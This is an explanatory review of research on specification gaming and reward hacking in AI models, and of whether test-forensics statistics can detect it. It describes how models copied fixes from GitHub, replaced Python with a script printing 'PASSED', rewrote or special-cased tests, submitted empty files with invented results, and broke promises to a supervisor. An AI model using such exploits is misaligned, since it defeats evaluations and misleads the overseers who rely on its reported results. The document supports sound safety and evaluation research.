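# Does specification gaming grow with AI capability, and can test-security statistics detect it?

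## What is specification gaming, and what do testing agencies do about cheating?

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal wording or scoring rule of a task while missing its purpose. People do it too. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the example of a student who gets a better mark by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing. In artificial intelligence, the problem arises wherever a system learns from a score or is judged by one. Agencies that run admissions tests and licensing exams face the same problem with human candidates, and over several decades they have developed statistics to detect cheating.

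OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a much-cited early case of specification gaming in AI. A program learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning (RL), which is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing performance well enough. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way up the track, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

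The fault lay in the choice of score, not the learning algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given score should count the boat as a success.

Reward hacking is specification gaming aimed at the reward or scoring mechanism, in training or in an evaluation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some researchers use the term only for training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines it more formally: optimisation shifts a model towards outputs that get a high score on the measure developers can compute but are worse by the standard they really care about.

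That definition fits training better than testing. If a model copies a correct bug fix from the web, the software works and a user may be happy, but the measurement suffers. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, Hamin and Edelman therefore define evaluation cheating by the gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has built it. A companion NIST page adds that only the evaluator's intent matters, so a model can cheat without understanding that it is breaking a rule. Evaluators don't have to determine what a model knew, but a count of cheating by this definition is not evidence of bad motives.

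A 2026 example comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test. Each task is based on a real change to a public software project. An AI agent receives the code from before the change and a description of what to do, and hidden tests grade the result. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

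So about a third of the copied successes disappeared, which means the model could often produce the copied answer some other way. How often a model games a test is different from how much the gaming inflates its score, and a study can report either. The gaming rate is the share of runs in which a model attempts an exploit. A reported rate needs to specify which runs it covers, because the same model can have very different rates across all runs, successful runs and runs on unusually hard tasks.

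### Contamination, runtime retrieval and tampering

A score can mislead because the model saw the answers in training, found them during the test, or interfered with the grading, and the remedies for these problems have little in common.

Contamination means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) checked for it in an older coding benchmark built from public projects. GPT-5 questioned three other models for up to 15 turns per task, varying its prompts to draw out memorized material. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the fix, including line numbers.

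Such memories can determine a model's grade. One task's hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a recollection that the parameter was added in about version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI compares this to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam.

In runtime retrieval, the model finds the known answer during the test, for example on the web or in leftover files. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a program called jq. The test machine's copy of jq already included the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and searched for the solution. Models can also learn retrieval during training. In *Through the looking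 glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin recount how a model in RL training at their company, Poolside, gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over one weekend. The model had learned to search for the future fix in the project's version history, which the team had left in the task files.

The line between legitimate retrieval and cheating is less clear than these cases suggest. For agents that answer research questions by searching the web, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage: the agent may find only a benchmark's name or question identifiers, context about the question, or a page with both the question and its answer. Only the third lets the agent copy the answer. Adams and colleagues hesitate over whether an agent cheated when it found a published program similar to the one it had to write, since much of engineering is adapting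 solved problems. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, counts a routine look through a project's full history as honest even if it reveals later changes, but counts a targeted search for the fix as reward hacking. Gui also counts recall from training as honest, because the model already has the knowledge when the run begins, so a contaminated model can have an inflated score and a gaming rate of zero under this rule.

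Tampering with the harness targets the grading itself. Dan and colleagues show how little this can take with a scripted agent that edits none of the project's code and replaces the computer's Python program with a script that prints "PASSED". The original SWE-Bench Pro harness gave it full marks. Some real agents were subtler. When they could not download a software component, they forged one outside the code they submitted. The forgery passed because the grader ran on the same machine, and it failed once the grader moved to a clean copy. The verifiers in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), another coding benchmark, take similar precautions. They rebuild each program from source and run it under an account that can neither write the reward file nor read the expected outputs.

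Blocking the network stops most retrieval but does not stop a model from recalling solutions from memory, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge. Grading on a clean machine stops tampering outside the submitted code, but an audit is still needed to find forgeries inside it. The field's terminology is confusing here. Hamin and Edelman use "solution contamination" for any access to a leaked solution, so their examples of it are agents looking things up on the internet, which is runtime retrieval.

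### Size, capability and training

In the claim that stronger models game more, "stronger" can refer to a model's size (its number of adjustable parameters), its capability (how well it does tasks honestly), or how much reinforcement learning (RL) its developers used to train it. Newer models often differ from older ones in all three, and studies that compare the two tend to use the terms interchangeably.

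Finding an exploit takes some skill. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that a very good algorithm may discover an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, a model with 4 billion parameters failed to find many types of hack even after researchers trained it on examples of exploits. But capability can also reduce the incentive to cheat, because a model that can do the task has less to gain. Gui found that attempts to cheat were rare on easy problems and usually began after an honest effort had stalled.

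RL offers a different mechanism, because it strengthens exploits that earn reward in training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each made up of a model and a version of it given further training that included RL. The later version gamed more often in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. Because each later version was built from the earlier one, size cannot explain the difference. Capability might explain part of it, since some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the more complicated tasks to have anything to exploit. Gui takes the training explanation further, calling the behaviour a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked their answers, and not a sign of intelligence.

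Training can also lower the rate of gaming. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and the more capable Astra never did. This is a single test, which OpenAI designed after an incident with its own models, so it is weak evidence about the general trend, but it does count against the idea that gaming must rise with capability.

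The frequency and sophistication of a model's gaming can also change independently. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence on whether they hack more often is mixed.

### What testing agencies look for

A high-stakes test is one whose result decides something that matters to the test-taker, such as a university place or a licence to practise medicine. Some candidates cheat, and invigilators miss some of them. What the agency always has afterwards is the answers. Analysts arrange them in a response matrix, a table of test-takers by items, where an item is one question or task, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here is an invented example with the items in order of difficulty:

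| | Q1 (easiest) | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 (hardest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bo | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Dee | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

All four have the same total. An analyst in test forensics, the study of cheating through its statistical traces, would ask whether Bo's pattern fits a person of Bo's ability, since Bo missed the easy items and solved the hard ones. Q5 and Q6 raise the question of whether items leaked, particularly if earlier candidates found them much harder. And Bo's and Dee's rows are identical, so perhaps they shared answers. (For that last question analysts usually go back to the raw answer sheets, because a 0 hides which wrong option each person chose.)

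To say how odd a row is, the analyst needs a prediction of what an honest one would look like. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that predict each answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The two-parameter model is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(-a(θ - b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, on a scale that analysts usually set so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of success. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability near b.

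If an item has a = 1 and b = 0, a test-taker at θ = 1 succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + exp(-1)), or about 73%. The probability is 50% at θ = 0 and 27% at θ = -1. If a is 2 instead, the same three people have chances of 88%, 50% and 12%, so the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply. The model doesn't account for lucky guesses, so for multiple-choice tests analysts often add a third parameter that sets a minimum probability of success.

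The model also assumes that, once θ is fixed, success on one item is independent of success on another, so the probability of a whole row is the product of the probabilities of its answers. Suppose the six items above all have a = 1, with difficulties running from -2.5 to 2.5 in steps of 1. Ada and Bo have the same total, so θ cancels from the ratio of their rows' probabilities. The ratio is exp(8), which means Bo's row is about 3,000 times less likely than Ada's, whatever ability they share. Person-fit statistics, which measure how improbable a pattern of answers is given the test-taker's ability, build on this kind of calculation.

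An AI benchmark also produces a response matrix, with models in place of people. This raises the questions of whether specification gaming becomes more or less common as models grow more capable, and whether the statistics of test forensics can detect it. If gaming rises with capability, scores are least trustworthy for the strongest models, whose scores matter most. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete about half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Loopholes also distort comparisons between models because, as NIST notes, they penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions.

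Whether specification gaming grows with capability also affects whether test-security statistics can detect it. Bo's row looks suspicious because Bo failed the easy items. A strong AI model that solves the easy items honestly and games the hard ones produces a row of 1s, which gets a high ability estimate under the two-parameter model.

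## What happens to gaming when model size or training is varied in an experiment?

Comparisons of released models can't separate the effects of size and training, but an experimenter can change one and hold the other fixed. Researchers first did this systematically in 2022, using small game-playing and control agents and language models far weaker than today's. The two best-known studies found conflicting effects of size.

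### The first experiments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained RL agents in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic response, blood-glucose monitoring and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, which are scores that stand in for the true objective but differ from it. The agents learned from the proxy while the researchers tracked the true reward. They made the agents more capable by enlarging the neural network, training for longer, allowing finer control over actions or reducing the noise in the agent's observations.

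More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell suddenly because the agent had switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic task, the true objective was a short average journey time and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks let cars merge onto the motorway. With a larger network, the agent stopped its car on the slip road, so traffic on the motorway stayed fast while the cars behind it waited indefinitely.

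Pan and colleagues called these switches phase transitions. They make gaming harder to forecast, because tests on the smaller agents would have given little warning. In the other four cases, though, added capability did not lower the true reward, so a stronger agent will not always exploit a flaw in the reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's scores. They then optimised language models against these smaller models using either RL or best-of-n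 sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest.

They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point. If KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the distance is d = √KL. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

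RL: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β have separate values for each method. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the improvement fades. The gold score peaks where the derivative is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for RL. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at a gain of 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to its starting value at d = 10, even though the imitation's score keeps rising. If β is 0.05 instead, the gold score peaks at a gain of 5 when d = 10.

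A larger reward model improved these curves. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the reward model's size, while for RL, β changed and a single value of α fitted all sizes. The size of the language model mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one gained less from optimisation because it performed better to begin with. The two models' gold scores peaked at about the same distance, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.

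So a fivefold increase in size did not make overoptimisation worse, in contrast to the traffic agents, though two sizes are weak evidence for a trend. The tasks also differed. The traffic reward had a specific loophole that only some networks found, while the imitation reward models had many small errors that any optimiser would end up exploiting. Experiments since then have mostly used coding tasks, where a loophole is usually a specific trick, as in the traffic task.

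### Larger models with the same loophole

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, repeated the size comparison with modern Qwen coding models. The models were trained by RL to solve programming problems, with rewards based on an incomplete set of tests. A program could pass these tests without solving the problem in three ways. One was to return an object that compares as equal to anything. A complete set of tests, not used in training, measured whether programs actually solved the problems. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and under 10% on the complete ones.

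By the end of training, hacks made up 8% of solutions from the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% from the 7-billion model and 65% from the 14-billion model. The tasks, the reward and the training budget were the same, so this is direct evidence that model size can affect how often a model hacks. One plausible reason is that RL can only strengthen an exploit the model has already produced, and a weak model may never produce one.

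Beigi and colleagues call this a threshold, but three model sizes are weak evidence for one. Their design also includes a 32-billion-parameter model, for which they give no hack rate. Instruction tuning (training to follow requests) may also confound the comparison. The 14-billion model had this tuning, but the 7-billion model may not have, since its score in the size comparison for explaining the flaws in the tests equals the score they give for the version without tuning. Part of the rise from 48% to 65% may therefore come from tuning.

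The length of training also mattered. In the 14-billion-parameter model's main run, the share of solutions passing the complete tests rose to 49% around step 100, then fell to 12%. Sustained hacking began at about step 164. If the run had been stopped at step 100, training on the flawed tests would have seemed to work well.

In a second experiment, cheating did not rise consistently with model size. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The models wrote their answer in one file, and a second file contained the test. They could edit both files, so they could also change the target or rewrite the test to accept anything. The researchers used RL to train eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, rewarding any submission that passed the test. Only two learned to cheat, one with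 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

Khalifa and colleagues then added a common step before RL, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the roughly 15,600 that passed the test. o4-mini had cheated, unprompted, in about 1.2% of these. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But after RL, two of the previously honest models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, had cheating rates above 96% in the final evaluation. Smaller models such as Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B stayed below 20%.

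That looks like an effect of size, but the training method changed with size too. The researchers trained all the parameters of the models with 3 and 4 billion, but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, for those with 7 and 8 billion. Llama 3.1 8B also stayed honest after the same preparation, so larger size alone was not enough to make a model cheat. The small models' resistance also depended on the fine-tuning examples. When Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 examples, 5% of which showed cheating, Llama 3.2 3B cheated about 80% of the time. This set had only 100 examples of cheating, while the larger set had nearly 190, so the proportion of cheating examples seems to have mattered more than their number.

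The examples also affected how the models cheated. The 3-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat from RL alone always changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach, while a 7-billion-parameter model that had seen o4-mini's examples almost always rewrote the test.

### Fixing the reward

If a loophole causes the gaming, closing it should stop the gaming even in a large model after long training. Beigi and colleagues tested this by copying their 14-billion-parameter model when 40% of its solutions were hacks, then training the copies further under different rewards. When the reward was based on the complete tests, the share of hacks fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. In other copies, they closed two of the three loopholes, and 85% to 91% of the hacks then used the third.

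But when the researchers restored the flawed tests after 80 steps of honest reward, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. During the honest phase, the model had kept its ability to explain how a wrong program could pass the flawed tests. A low gaming rate under a good reward is therefore weak evidence of what the same model will do under a bad one.

Of the repairs Khalifa and colleagues tried in the Countdown experiment, removing the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data before RL worked best. They then ran the same RL with the loophole still open. Cheating stayed near zero, and the 7-billion-parameter model solved about 78% of the puzzles. Telling the model not to edit the test also reduced cheating, but it lowered honest performance, and the stricter of two such instructions reduced honest success to zero.

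The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the problem in a production system. The Qwen Team at Alibaba was training a coding agent by RL on real software bugs whose fixes exist online. The team took the usual precautions of deleting the later project history and the link from the local copy to GitHub. In the later stages of RL, the agent learned to reconnect the project to GitHub or to download the full history with other commands. The team could not disconnect the network because the agent needed it to install software and read documentation.

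They therefore blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a network tool such as git, curl or wget, and told the agent why. The agent learned to retrieve the known fixes when trained without this block, but when it was trained with the block, the team found by manual inspection that reward hacking had effectively stopped. The average attempt also grew from 50 to 130 turns with the block, as the agent learned to work for longer. The team attributes the new exploits to rising capability, but in a single training run capability and the number of RL steps rise together. They also report benchmark scores for the two runs without a gaming rate for either, so the comparison is better evidence that the block works than of how often the model cheated.

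Poolside's coding agent, described earlier, found the same kind of shortcut, and so did Xiaomi's. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi's agent downloaded the latest version of the plotting library matplotlib to read the repaired file. Its developers now use an agent to look for shortcuts in each task. They close the ones it finds, then run the search again.

Access to a shortcut does not always raise a score. *SWE-Master* (2026) blocked another coding agent's attempts to look up fixes during both fine-tuning and RL. When the block was lifted for a test, the agent's score fell slightly. The paper attributes this to the agent never having practised these exploits and being better at solving the problems honestly.

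### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

The experiments described so far trained models in the presence of a loophole. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead measured how often 13 finished models from four companies took shortcuts. Its tasks involve processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged datasets. Unlike the tasks in ImpossibleBench, another benchmark, they can be done honestly. Each has six steps, which a model attempts separately or in chains.

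In one log-searching task, the honest method takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the files, found an index meant for the grader and copied the answers from it in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a statistical model. It read the checking program, found that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

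Fixed rules flag such events in the logs, and an attempt counts as an exploit whether or not the answer is correct. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms among the flagged runs and no exploits among the unflagged ones. The exploit rate is the share of scored attempts with at least one exploit.

| Model | Success (%) | Exploit rate, standard tasks (%) | Exploit rate, hard tasks (%) |
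|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 84.8 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
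| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Success predicts exploitation poorly here. The two models with the highest success rates, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3, have exploit rates of 0% and 11.8%. Across the 13 models, the correlation between success rate and exploit rate is only about 0.26. Thaman points instead to training, since within each company's range the models that rely most on RL for reasoning exploit more. That grouping is partly a judgment, because outsiders can't inspect the training. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet counts as the more reasoning-oriented of Anthropic's models, although it is older than the two with no recorded exploits.

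The two DeepSeek models give a cleaner comparison. They started from the same pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, so size and pretraining can't explain the difference between them. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of attempts and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap was similar in all four kinds of task.

RL alone may not explain the difference either. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the pretrained model. It made V3 mainly by fine-tuning on example answers, though its technical report also describes some RL. The two models therefore differ in the amount and kind of RL and in whether they were fine-tuned on examples. The difference in exploitation could come from RL teaching R1-Zero to exploit or from fine-tuning teaching V3 not to. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to give both models the same fine-tuning and then apply RL to only one. Thaman calls the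 comparison observational for this reason.

#### What the samples can support

Each model attempted 40 six-step tasks, ten of each kind, and 35 chains. Thaman counts each step and each chain as one observation, which gives 40 × 6 + 35 = 275 per model. With that many observations, a model with zero exploits could have a true exploit rate of up to 1.3%, at 95% confidence. But the steps of one task share the same data, so they may not be independent. Counting each task and each chain once gives 75 observations and raises the upper limit to 4.8%.

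The gap between V3 and R1-Zero is large enough to detect even under this stricter count. Differences between neighbours in the table, such as o1 and o3-mini, are too small to detect under either count. Thaman acknowledges that the samples also cannot show that either Claude 4.5 model's rate really rises on hard tasks.

Some of the percentages are also hard to reconcile with the sample. Thaman gives V3's rate for each kind of task as between 0.4% and 0.8%. But with 60 separate steps of each kind, a single exploit would be 1.7%, and it would still be at least 1% if every step of every chain were counted. The figures must involve some weighting or additional runs, so the precise rates are less reliable than the order of magnitude.

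#### Harder tasks and a harder environment

The hard versions of the tasks have two to ten times as much data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, but the same shortcuts. Honest successes took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, which would be very unlikely if difficulty made no difference. In chains, exploitation jumped when the length reached five steps. The fifth step is the first whose result the model can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data.

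Thaman also tested a hardened version, designed to make cheating more difficult, that removes unnecessary files, randomises intermediate outputs, verifies each step and runs the grader where the model can't reach it. Averaged over the models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference well within chance. The 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the standard rates in the table, so this comparison probably used a different mix of tasks. Moving and protecting the grader was the most effective single change, cutting exploits by 41.5%. The models did not change, so the hardened rate reflects the opportunities that remain, and a model with a strong tendency to exploit could still score near zero.

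### More RL for the same model

Thaman's sibling models differ in all of their training after pretraining. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) instead follows one model through one RL run. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used four checkpoints of o3, which are copies OpenAI saved at successive points in training. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training.

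The researchers measured reward-seeking, which is how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model does not necessarily game anything, because when the grader rewards what the developer wants, it behaves like a model that follows the developer's intentions. To tell the two apart, the researchers had to make the model believe that the grader and the developer disagree.

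Højmark and colleagues did this by fine-tuning a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one version, the documents state that OpenAI's grader rewards one coding style and that users prefer another. A second copy of the checkpoint learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare

R(grader prefers style f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer style f)

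where R is the share of solutions that use style f. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. For most results they first convert each rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that rates near 0% or 100% still leave room for a measurable change.

The reversal is there because a model that learns only that the grader likes a style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. Fine-tuning also avoids stating the grader's preference in the prompt, which a capable model might recognise as a test.

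The researchers first tested the method on models trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right one, though the model trained to please users often seemed to favour the grader. They then applied the method to o3 with 14 coding evaluations. Later checkpoints favoured the grader over users, leadership and an invented European law more strongly than earlier ones did. Results changed little for conflicts that did not involve the grader, but they should have changed more if later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better.

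Longer RL made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one task, a model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish without the tool. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time and an early checkpoint 40%. When they described a grader that rewards honesty, the late checkpoint was the more honest of the two, breaking the promise 9% of the time compared with 24%. The gap between the two grader conditions was about 0.7 in log-odds for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

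Model size stayed fixed, which suggests that longer RL training caused the increase in gaming. But the model also became more capable during the run, and the increase was weaker or unclear on two of the four evaluations that the researchers also used to check the method. They note that the result comes from a single run of one model family.

To connect reward-seeking with actual gaming, they tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in environments where editing the tests earned reward. On one coding style, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Training that rewards cheating thus seems to increase reward-seeking, but by very different amounts in different models.

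In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, but did not find the effect. Olmo's RL may not produce reward-seeking. However, Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up.

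A theory of which traits RL strengthens would help to explain such differences. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) proposes one, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore one possible pressure, training diversity. Its hypothesis is that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

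Suppose a model trains on 10,000 attempts. If they all come from one environment, a trick specific to that environment can earn reward 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, the trick can earn reward only 100 times, while a habit of working out what the grader checks can earn reward in every environment. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diversity is needed, and the relationship is roughly a power law.

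If the hypothesis holds, two models of the same size, trained for the same length, could differ in how much they seek reward. Developers also couldn't rely on varied environments alone to eliminate gaming, because training on more environments may make a model less likely to use any specific trick but more likely to look for tricks in general.

### Which variable each experiment implicates

| Study | What the researchers changed | Variable implicated |
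|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Network size, training time, action control, observation noise | Size and length of RL, given a flawed reward |
| Gao and colleagues | Size of the language model and of the reward model | Quality of the reward; little effect of language-model size |
| Beigi and colleagues | Model size; reward during training | Size and quality of the reward |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Share of cheating examples before RL | Training data; size unclear |
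| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Access to known fixes during RL | Quality of the reward |
| Thaman | Training after the pretrained model; task difficulty; security | Training as a whole; opportunity to cheat |
| Højmark and colleagues | Length of RL | Length of RL, for reward-seeking |

Of the three factors, reward quality has the strongest evidence of an effect on gaming. Beigi et al. and the Qwen Team each kept the starting model fixed and closed the loophole, and gaming nearly disappeared. Longer RL seems to matter mainly because it gives a model more chances to find a loophole and more reward for using it. The evidence is weakest for model size, since it comes from a few comparisons in which larger models sometimes game more and sometimes do not.

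None of these experiments isolates capability, because increasing a model's size or training also makes it better at honest work. Thaman's hard tasks come closest, because they raise the difficulty while the model's abilities stay the same. Exploitation rose when tasks became harder to solve honestly, so greater honest ability could well reduce gaming on a fixed set of tasks.

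## Do benchmarks built to measure gaming find more of it in stronger models?

In Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, a model's success rate did little to predict how often it took shortcuts. The trends differ across three other coding benchmarks. Stronger models generally gamed more on ImpossibleBench. On EvilGenie, gaming fell with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models. On SpecBench, gaming seemed to fall with capability across all the models, but its measure of gaming also rises when a model is simply bad at the task.

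### ImpossibleBench

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification. In one task, the specification implies that the right answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test expects 3. A correct program fails, so any program that passes must have departed from the specification. Nobody has to read the code to find this out, as they usually would with ordinary tests.

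One kind of alteration, called one-off, changes the expected answer in a single test, and a model can pass by adding a special case for that input. The other kind, called conflicting, keeps the original test and adds a second one that expects a different answer for the same input. To pass both, a model has to edit the tests or use a trick, such as writing a function that counts its calls and returns a different answer on the second one.

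Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations for 349 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The researchers checked that neither the original fix nor the unchanged code could pass the bug-fixing tasks, but they could not check the contest problems this way because LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions. The models could read and edit the tests, but the researchers told them not to edit them, and to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the specification.

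On the one-off bug-fixing tasks, GPT-5 passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. Models cheated much less on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. The benchmark measures capability by a model's score on the original, unaltered tasks, and the higher-scoring of the eight models generally cheated more. Among the Claude models, however, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7, although they were newer and more capable.

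Eight models from a few companies are limited evidence for a trend, and ImpossibleBench's scoring may exaggerate it. The cheating rate is the share of impossible tasks that a model passes, so a weak model that tries to rig the tests and fails gets the same score as one that never tried. Some of the rise with capability could therefore come from stronger models being better at cheating rather than trying it more often.

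The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting bug-fixing tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used a mix of editing tests, adding special cases, recording earlier calls and redefining what "equal" means.

#### Prompts, test access and a way out

Small changes to the set-up changed cheating rates more than most differences between models. On the conflicting contest problems, Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts that all forbade editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of tasks under the two loosest prompts. Under the strictest, which told them to stop if a test was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. The wording mattered less on the bug-fixing tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate on the conflicting versions from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

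Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them. It did not stop models from writing special cases for the tests or redefining comparisons.

In the standard set-up, a model that submitted an honest program learned that it had failed and had to keep going. The researchers also tried letting models use a phrase that ended the run and flagged the task for a human. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting bug-fixing tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's fell much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore seems to have depended on having no accepted way to report a broken task.

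#### A rerun with newer models

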